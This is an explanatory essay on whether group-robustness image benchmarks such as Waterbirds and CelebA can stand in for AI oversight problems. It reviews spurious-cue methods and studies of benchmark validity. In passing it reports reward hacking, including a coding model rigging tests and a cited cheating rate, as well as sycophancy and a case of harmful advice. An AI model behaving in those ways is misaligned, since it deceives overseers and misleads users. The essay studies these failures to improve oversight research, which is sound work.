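# Are group-robustness vision benchmarks valid stand-ins for alignment oversight problems?

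## What the benchmarks test and what oversight requires

A group-robustness benchmark is a dataset that tests whether a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has learned what its designers intended or a shortcut that usually gives the same answer. The best-known example is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds are over water and most of the land birds are over land, so a classifier can label most of the images correctly from the background alone. Such a classifier would label a duck standing in a wood as a land bird.

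In AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), oversight means judging what a system does and using those judgements to train it. It can go wrong in a way that looks much the same. Suppose users rate an assistant's answers and tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them. Most of what users say is true, so answers that agree with them are usually accurate too. But when a user insists that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant agrees, the user gives that answer the highest rating.

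Some researchers studying how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check have tested methods on the bird pictures, or on datasets built the same way. These experiments are inexpensive, and everyone knows the right answers. But that knowledge is also a problem, because whoever labelled the duck knew it was a duck, while a person overseeing an AI may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong. The user with flu, for example, gave top marks to a wrong answer and may never find out.

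### Cues, groups and averages

In the bird pictures the background is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but is not what the label is about. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and sorted its examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The bird and the background point to the same answer in two groups and to different answers in the other two, whose pictures are conflict cases.

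Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the model with the lowest average error over all n training examples:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer on example i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A small group has little effect on that average. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a classifier that got all of them wrong could still be 98.8% accurate on the training set. This is why there is a second score, worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

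### What an overseer has to judge

The overseer is the person, model or automatic check whose judgement supplies the training signal. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task, as when a coding model rigs the tests that its program should pass. It is common on hard problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a 45% rate of attempted cheating by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

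Both problems get worse when the overseer knows less than the system. Scalable oversight methods help an overseer judge work that the overseer could not judge reliably unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. They noted that no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, which left little to test such methods on. Capable models have since arrived, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, which are testbeds for problems they cannot yet study directly.

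Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They contrast these with deciding whether an image contains a bus, a task that is hard to define precisely but easy for people to judge. Telling a duck from a sparrow is the same sort of task, so what makes Waterbirds hard for a classifier is quite different from what makes oversight hard for people.

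### A sound signal that fits two goals, and a flawed signal

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways a system can come to behave wrongly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines goal misgeneralization as learning an unintended goal that is consistent with the training data but produces bad results in new situations; it defines specification gaming as exploiting a flaw in the specification itself, where the reward or the data gives the system an incentive to do something its designers do not want.

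The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment for each. In the first, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The reward was correct, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the second, the problem was the human feedback used to train the AI systems. The systems grew more persuasive, and evaluators believed their answers more often, though the answers were right no more often than before.

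A hypothetical training set might contain 950 examples on which the cue and the right answer agree, and either 50 examples on which they conflict or none.

| Training data | Score of the intended rule | Score of the rule "follow the cue" |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict cases | 950 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
| 50 conflict cases, labelled correctly | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| 50 conflict cases, labelled to match the cue | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

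The coin game had no conflict cases, so the data could not separate the two rules and the outcome depended on which one was easier for the network to learn. Waterbirds has correctly labelled conflict cases, so training can give them more weight. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, does this by minimizing the error of the worst group instead of the average error. But if users rewarded agreement even when they were wrong, the labels in the conflict cases would match the cue, and giving those cases more weight would produce a sycophant faster. Worst-group accuracy computed from the same ratings would also be misleading, because an assistant that always told the truth would get every conflict case "wrong" and score zero in its worst group. This is a systematic label error, a mistake the overseer makes repeatedly on a recognizable kind of input, and more data of the same sort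 does not average it away.

The image benchmarks are therefore much closer to misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as an instance of it, and one of their examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. On their account, the problem arises when two versions of a model both do well on the training data but differ on new data. Waterbirds fits that description in a slightly odd way. The ordinary network classified every training picture correctly, including the conflict cases, but got 40% of the new pictures in its worst group wrong. It had apparently memorized the conflict cases and learned to classify other pictures by their background.

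In real systems, it can be hard to tell misgeneralization from a faulty training signal. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The 2022 paper suggests that training mostly on innocent questions may have taught it to be informative whatever the question, which would be misgeneralization. But the people labelling its answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so perhaps they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, which would make the training signal faulty. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

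Sycophancy can arise from correct labels that fit more than one rule, or from raters who reward the wrong responses. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a way to produce it from training data in which the user's answer is always correct and the model always confirms it. Every label is right, but the data fit "confirm what the user says" as well as "confirm what is true". Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar possibility for real preference data. If users mostly make valid claims, the data may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a broader link between agreement and reward. The DeepMind researchers include the second route among their possible causes, suggesting that raters may have favoured responses that matched their own views. A method that does well on Waterbirds has a decent chance of working against the first cause, but there is no obvious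 reason it would help when the raters are wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) makes the same point about deception, arguing that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms and that a fix for one may not transfer to the other.

### Three uses of a stand-in

How much this matters depends on what the stand-in is for. The least demanding use is to show that a failure can occur, and one clear case, such as the wolf classifier, is enough for that. A single case doesn't show much about how often the failure occurs, though. The 2022 paper acknowledges that many of its examples were deliberately designed to display misgeneralization, so they give little information about how likely it is in practice. A clean result doesn't prove safety either. In the discussion of *three types of model organism*, a short LessWrong post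 about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, one contributor remarks that such models can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but never that it doesn't.

Ranking methods requires more of a benchmark, because the method that wins on it must also be the one that would win on the real problem. Evidence from ordinary computer vision is somewhat encouraging. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews the evidence on ImageNet, for years the central benchmark for image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. The order also held up well on other image collections. However, these are all image-classification tasks, and none replaces sound labels with a mistaken overseer's judgements, which could easily reverse a ranking,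 as the table above suggests.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied interpretability techniques, which look for unwanted behaviour in a model's internal workings. They found that when these techniques are tested on models deliberately made to misbehave, the results depend strongly on how those models were trained. A ranking of the techniques might therefore partly reflect the training methods used to create the test models.

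The most ambitious use of these benchmarks is to predict how well a method will work. If a technique lifts worst-group accuracy on bird images from 60% to 85%, that gain doesn't show how much less sycophantic the technique will make an assistant. Absolute scores on ImageNet did not carry over even to a near-copy of ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general rule as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A, and that the broader the inference, the more assumptions need evidence of their own. They compare the argument to a bridge with several spans, an analogy from educational testing, because it can fail if one span does, even if the others hold.

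### Five questions for any stand-in

A good first check on the step from image benchmarks to oversight is whether the labels on conflict cases are correct. In Waterbirds, they mostly are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds", so the original contains mistakes, but some mislabelled birds are a much smaller problem than labels that follow the background would be.

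It also matters whether the method sees labelled conflict cases, since correct labels help only if the method can use them. Even limited exposure can help a lot. In the 2022 paper, the agent learned to go for the coin when the coin's position varied even mildly during training. An overseer who cannot tell when the user is wrong cannot provide such examples. If the overseer could provide many of them, there would be less need for the method.

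Group-robustness methods usually need some prior knowledge of the spurious cue, which overseers may not have. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups using prior knowledge of what might mislead a classifier, and later methods need less of it. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.4% for group DRO, which uses group labels throughout, and 86.7% for JTT, which needs them only for validation, when researchers use held-out data to choose settings. For sycophancy, the cue is fairly obvious because the user has usually just stated an opinion, but nobody knows in advance what flaw the next coding model will find in its tests.

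The learner's behaviour also does not change the photographs in a benchmark. A classifier that relies on the background has no effect on how many ducks are photographed in woods. In oversight, the learner's behaviour often does change the data, because the overseer judges answers that the model itself produced, and training on those judgements favours errors that the overseer misses. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pressure to concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A learner can also change its own data without an overseer. In a small example from the 2022 paper, an agent in a simulated forest earned reward for chopping trees, got good at it, and usually cut down every tree before it learned restraint. This left it in a treeless world that its earlier experience did not cover.

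The last question is whether ground truth, meaning the correct answer, is available for scoring but hidden from the method. Without ground truth, no one can tell whether the method worked, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* notes that it is often unknown for naturally occurring misalignment. If the method has access to it, the experiment no longer resembles a situation in which the overseer does not know the answer. Access can be indirect. Researchers working on Waterbirds commonly choose their settings, and decide when to stop training, by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation pictures, so the correct answers on conflict cases influence the result. Bowman and colleagues describe a design that prevents this, which they took from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts work with the model without help from experts, who only judge at the end how well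 the non-experts did. In their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified this by scoring the answers against the existing answer keys of two question sets instead of using experts.

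## Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, using the outlines marked in that dataset, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds such as albatrosses and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

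In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird are on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, only half are, because a test set as skewed as the training set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, too few for a reliable score. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark a bit artificial. Someone with a real dataset would normally split off a validation set at random, so it would be as skewed as the rest.

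The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, according to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The original paper gives the same figure for waterbirds on land. Some papers swap the groups by mistake. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The error is easy to miss because 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background either way.

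CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The spurious cue is gender, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Unlike the bird pictures, these are ordinary photographs, so Sagawa and colleagues could not produce more pictures of blond men for the test set, which has only 180.

### How ordinary training fails

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy varied a lot between groups.

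| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 95.1% |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 99.3% |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 89.1% |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 47.2% |

Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 95.6% on CelebA. For the Waterbirds average, researchers conventionally weight each group by its share of the training set, in which nearly every bird appears in its usual habitat. The unweighted share of test pictures that the network got right works out at about 86%.

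The two datasets are less alike than they look. Using the background alone, a rule would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures correctly. The matching rule for CelebA, that women are blond and men are not, would be right only 55% of the time, because most of the women aren't blond either. Answering "not blond" every time would score 85%. Gender is therefore useful mostly as evidence that a man is not blond, and part of the difficulty is that blond hair is rare. The network did worse on blond women, whom the gender rule classifies correctly, than on women who were not blond, whom it misclassifies.

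### Giving small groups more weight

The most direct remedy is to multiply each example's error by a weight that depends on its group g:

weighted error = (1/n) Σ w_g ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w_g = n / n_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group. A waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and each group has the same total weight. Drawing examples from every group equally often has the same effect on average. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA.

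Idrissi and colleagues tested a cruder version that cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds. A network trained on those 224 reached 89.1% accuracy in its worst group, slightly above the 87.1% they got from GroupDRO, though the difference is within the error bars. They concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data. If the tasks are too easy, we may not learn much from Waterbirds about hard supervision problems.

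Written out, the objective of GroupDRO (the letters stand for distributionally robust optimization) is:

minimize over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. During training, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and updates the network on each example in proportion to its group's weight. So a group's weight depends on how badly the network is doing on it, whatever the group's size. On the image datasets, GroupDRO did only about 3 and 6 points better than the fixed weights. The difference was much bigger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training, while GroupDRO did 11 points better.

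Neither method does much if the network can memorize its training set. Once it classifies every training picture correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, including the group with the largest loss. With standard settings, GroupDRO scored 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorization, either with a strong penalty on large parameter values or by stopping training early. With the penalty, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% on CelebA. But the same penalty lowered ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds, because a network that can't fit everything lowers its average error by fitting the big groups. The results therefore depend heavily on settings that someone has to choose.

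### Training again on the mistakes

JTT, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, avoids the work of labelling every training background by trying to find the conflict cases itself:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on the full training set, with each of those examples repeated many times.

The idea is that a network learns the background first, so its early mistakes are mostly pictures in which the background is misleading. This roughly held on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land were 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the mistakes, which included 87.5% of all the waterbirds on land. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher than ordinary training achieved on Waterbirds and 34 points higher on CelebA.

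Liu and colleagues also replaced every picture in the first network's set of mistakes with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work as a rough group detector, and the particular pictures in the set matter very little.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds them up with different weights to produce an answer. In a method they call deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features of an ordinarily trained network and replaced only the last layer. The new layer is a logistic regression fitted to a small set of validation pictures with equal numbers from every group. The smallest Waterbirds group in the validation data has 133 pictures, so each balanced Waterbirds set had 532 across the four groups. They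 repeated the fit ten times with different random subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about as good as GroupDRO, with very little computation.

It works because the network has already learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then testing them on normal pictures and on pictures of birds on a plain grey background.

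| Training pictures | Worst group, normal test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any conflict cases and got most of its worst group wrong, yet with the background removed it could tell the birds apart almost as well as any of the others. Its features included information about the bird, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

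In the last row, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had no chance to learn that waterbirds go with water, but it still got a quarter of its worst group wrong on normal pictures. So some of the failure under ordinary training is probably confusion from busy backgrounds rather than reliance on the cue.

All of these networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining on synthetic images, each made of an easy picture above a harder one. But when the easy picture predicted the label perfectly and the intended feature was hard to learn (telling cars from trucks), the network's features did not contain enough information for the method to recover the right answer.

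This finding is perhaps the best reason for people interested in oversight to care about these datasets. If a sycophantic assistant internally represents whether the user is right, a few hundred reliable judgements might be enough to make it use that information. But the Waterbirds result doesn't show that assistants represent this, and the results on harder synthetic images show that a network may not represent the feature it needs.

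### What information each remedy uses

The remedies differ more in what people have to supply than in their scores. Kirichenko and colleagues collected the scores below, partly from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Not used | Not used | 74.9% | 46.9% |
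| Cutting groups to equal size | Used | Used to choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| GroupDRO | Used | Used to choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| JTT | Not used | Used to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Not used | Used to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues ran GroupDRO on CelebA with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, instead of gender. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. So a rough guess at the cue can provide most of the improvement, which is encouraging for overseers who only partly know what is misleading their system.

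Like any method that gives conflict cases more weight, these remedies need correct labels on those cases, and JTT could do particularly badly without them. Suppose the person labelling the birds had gone by the background. The first network would learn the background, and its predictions would match nearly all of those labels, including the wrong ones. Its few "mistakes" might well be pictures on which it had identified the bird correctly, and the second round of training would then train against identifying the bird correctly.

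### Methods that claim to need no group labels

As its full title states, the JTT paper improves group robustness "without Training Group Information", but much of the method's success depends on group labels in the validation set. Liu and colleagues report that when they instead used average validation accuracy to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both scores are below those of their ordinarily trained network, whose settings they had chosen with group labels. Learning from Failure, a similar method, dropped from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA.

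Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern across seven methods. Choosing settings without group labels lowered scores by between 10 and 24 points on average over four datasets, and they concluded that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. When they used the labels to pick settings, even ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, almost as good as JTT, and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 75.6% for JTT in their experiments.

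JTT doesn't need many labels. It still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, although it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. Someone could label 119 backgrounds in a few minutes, but only if they already suspected that the background was a problem. Liu and colleagues make this point, and in oversight, not knowing what to label is a bigger obstacle than the work of labelling.

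Group labels on the validation set can be avoided. LaBonte and colleagues chose among several class-balancing methods using worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. On both image datasets, they made the same choice they would have made with group labels. However, they were choosing from a short list of sensible options, which is easier than tuning JTT.

A few methods use no group labels at any stage. One is PruSC, which Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) propose in *Out of Spuriousity*. It clusters the training pictures by the network's internal features, finds examples whose label differs from most of their cluster, and trains a slimmed-down version of the network on a sample that includes them. PruSC reached 89.7% on CelebA, level with the best methods that use validation labels, but only 82.5% on Waterbirds, where those methods score about 90% to 93%. Le and colleagues also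 tried last-layer retraining on a set picked by their clustering, with equal numbers from each class but not necessarily from each group. It scored 75.5% on Waterbirds, barely above ordinary training, so most of the benefit of retraining came from knowing the groups.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, take a simpler approach by rescaling the features so that all directions vary equally before fitting the last layer. Without this step, the layer tends to favour features that vary a lot between pictures, which often include spurious cues. The method needs no knowledge of the cue, and they report better robustness on the standard benchmarks. However, it relies on spurious cues varying more than the intended feature, so it would presumably do little against a cue that didn't.

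### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Larger and newer pretrained models have not solved the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match pictures with text, on Waterbirds without training them on it. Their worst-group accuracy was 51.3% and 50.9%, respectively. Neither model had seen the skewed training set, so their trouble with backgrounds must come from pretraining. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks with 3 million to about 100 million parameters and found that larger ones generally did better in their worst group only if the classes were suitably balanced.

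The right way to balance classes depends on the dataset. Discarding pictures from the larger class until the classes are equal in size helps on CelebA, where the blond men are in the smaller class and so are all kept. It hurts on Waterbirds because it also discards about two-thirds of the landbirds on water. A researcher who had tried this method on only one of these datasets would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

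Zaazou and Thomas then got above 90% on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict cases in its training or validation data, which they believe nobody had done before. Retraining the last layer fails on this version because there is no balanced set to retrain on. Their method pastes each bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the model's features over all of them, so the backgrounds largely cancel out. It then trains the model to produce that average whatever the background. This is a real advance, but the random backgrounds substitute for the missing conflict cases, and the birds and scenes come from the same collections as Waterbirds. The method also required Zaazou and Thomas to know that the background was the problem and to have a way to swap it.

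The best methods have little room left to improve on these datasets. They score around 93% on Waterbirds, above the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training a network on evenly mixed backgrounds. Some of the remaining errors may be correct predictions, since the dataset contains mislabelled birds. On CelebA, one percentage point of worst-group accuracy is fewer than two photographs. The datasets still separate methods that use group labels at some stage from most of those that use none, but they are much less useful for comparing methods with the same information. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences on either dataset among methods that used group labels in training, or among those that didn't.

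How researchers run an experiment can affect scores more than which method they use. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds has produced worst-group scores of 60.0%, 72.6%, 74.9% and 85.5% in four of the papers above. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which uses both datasets and refits only the last layer, reports a range of 20% to 84% for ordinary training, and large gaps between its own results and published ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026) still report results for new methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, and both helpfully list the group labels that each method uses. But *SAGE* takes the scores of competing methods from the papers that reported them. Because scores for ordinary training alone vary by 25 points, a lead of two or three points over a copied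 score is very weak evidence that a method is better.

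## Whether group-robustness benchmarks agree with one another

If Waterbirds measures how well methods cope with spurious cues in general, the methods that do best on it should also do well on other datasets built for the same purpose. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these methods often don't. The researchers took published scores for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a software library that runs every method on every dataset by the same procedure, and calculated how strongly the worst-group scores on each pair of datasets correlated.

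Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ contains photographs of everyday objects, plants and animals, and its cue is the setting, such as grass, water or dim light. Last-layer retraining scored best on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++.

The methods' scores varied on both datasets, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points around an average of 78.4% on Waterbirds and 5.8 points around 37.8% on NICO++, so the disagreement isn't explained by noise among nearly equal scores. Bell and colleagues found the same sort of disagreement in WILDS, another collection of benchmarks. If a ranking from Waterbirds doesn't hold for other photographs with misleading settings, there is little reason to trust it for an overseer's mistakes.

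### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training has to do much worse on some of the benchmark's groups than on others, because otherwise there is nothing to fix. Different methods have to get different scores, or the benchmark can't rank them. The benchmark also has to agree with others that pose a similar problem, and agree less with those that don't.

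To apply the last requirement, they needed a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Counting how often the cue and the label occur together isn't enough, since a network may be unable to use the cue. If random noise covered every background in Waterbirds, the count would stay the same but the backgrounds would mislead nobody. Their measure, K, therefore compares two trained networks:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

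X is the set of pictures in the worst test group, and Y is their correct labels. M_ERM is a network after ordinary training, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with more weight on small groups. Each P is the probability a network gives to the correct labels. A high K means reweighting makes the correct labels much more likely, so reliance on the cue was probably a large part of the difficulty. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference to that probability.

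Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or put noise over the birds, and it fell when they put noise over the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, which had exactly the same K as the original.

They then scored each benchmark on the three requirements. The two "spread" columns below give standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher number is better.

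| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups after ordinary training | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, and Waterbirds shares the top score on the third. They are among the better benchmarks available for comparing ways to remove a cue researchers already know about. K also helps explain why their results conflict with those from NICO++, which has a K of −0.47. The difficulty of NICO++ doesn't seem to come from a spurious cue, so a method that is good at removing one has no particular advantage there.

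CelebA has the highest K, but this value probably reflects both the rarity of blond hair and the gender cue, because giving small groups more weight corrects for both.

ImageNetBG, which sorts pictures into nine broad classes, fails all three requirements. But the SubpopBench version has no background labels, so methods that normally balance groups can only balance classes. This would probably produce a K near zero whether or not networks rely on the backgrounds.

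The result for MultiNLI, whose cue is the presence of negation words, is also doubtful. Bell and colleagues computed K with an image network on the image datasets and a language model on the text datasets, and they say the two kinds of value are not comparable. But only one other benchmark in their comparison is text, so MultiNLI's score on the third requirement must depend on comparisons with image datasets. Also, GroupDRO helped on MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments but reweighting didn't, so a negative K may only mean that reweighting is the wrong remedy. Bell and colleagues recalculated K with GroupDRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across all their datasets, but they could still differ on a single dataset such as MultiNLI.

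The two image benchmarks have drawn other criticisms. Bell and colleagues think researchers should stop using CelebA, because its gender labels are other people's binary judgements of the person pictured and could reinforce harmful views. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, object that both datasets are too simple, because each has two classes and four groups, and networks learn the spurious cue very early in training.

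Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun, a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. One version has a cue that networks learn quickly, and the other has a cue that they learn more slowly. JTT, which uses a network's early mistakes to find conflict cases, scored 63.5% in the worst group with the fast cue and 55.8% with the slow one. Balancing the groups with known labels scored 64.4% with the fast cue and 69.9% with the slow one. A researcher who tested only the fast version would have found the two methods about equally good.

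### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest using K to choose a method for a new dataset. The user would measure the dataset's K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. Bell and colleagues tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. For comparison, they tried GroupDRO, which had the best average across all benchmarks, and ReSample, which balances the training data by resampling it and had the best average across valid benchmarks.

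| New dataset | Nearest valid benchmark | GroupDRO | ReSample | Best method on nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | ColoredMNIST | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
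| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

CheXpert contains chest X-rays, ColoredMNIST has coloured handwritten digits, MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and Dollar Street has household objects from around the world. The nearest-benchmark rule gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But its gains were mostly a fraction of a point, and on MetaShift it did almost eight points worse than ReSample. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy is 71.8% for the rule, 72.3% for ReSample and 71.5% for GroupDRO. This comparison puts the rule at a slight disadvantage, because the two averages used to pick ReSample and GroupDRO apparently include the dataset being tested. Even so, the results are weak evidence that measuring K is worth the effort.

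MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmark, with a K of 0.80, is not very close. Citybirds is more worrying, because Waterbirds is about as close a stand-in for it as we could hope for. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, but it scored 88.5% on Citybirds, two points below the best method there. In the published scores, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, so the top method differed between sets of runs even on a single benchmark.

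On Dollar Street, image classifiers do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, so region could plausibly be a spurious cue. However, K is low on this dataset, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for removing spurious cues are much use for reducing that bias. A gap between groups can have causes other than a spurious cue, and the same could be true of gaps in an overseer's reliability across topics.

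### Test sets on which the cue still works

A related family of benchmarks tests domain generalization, which is how well a model performs on data from a new source. For example, researchers might train a model on X-rays from several hospital systems and test it on X-rays from another. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training sources, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from the new source.

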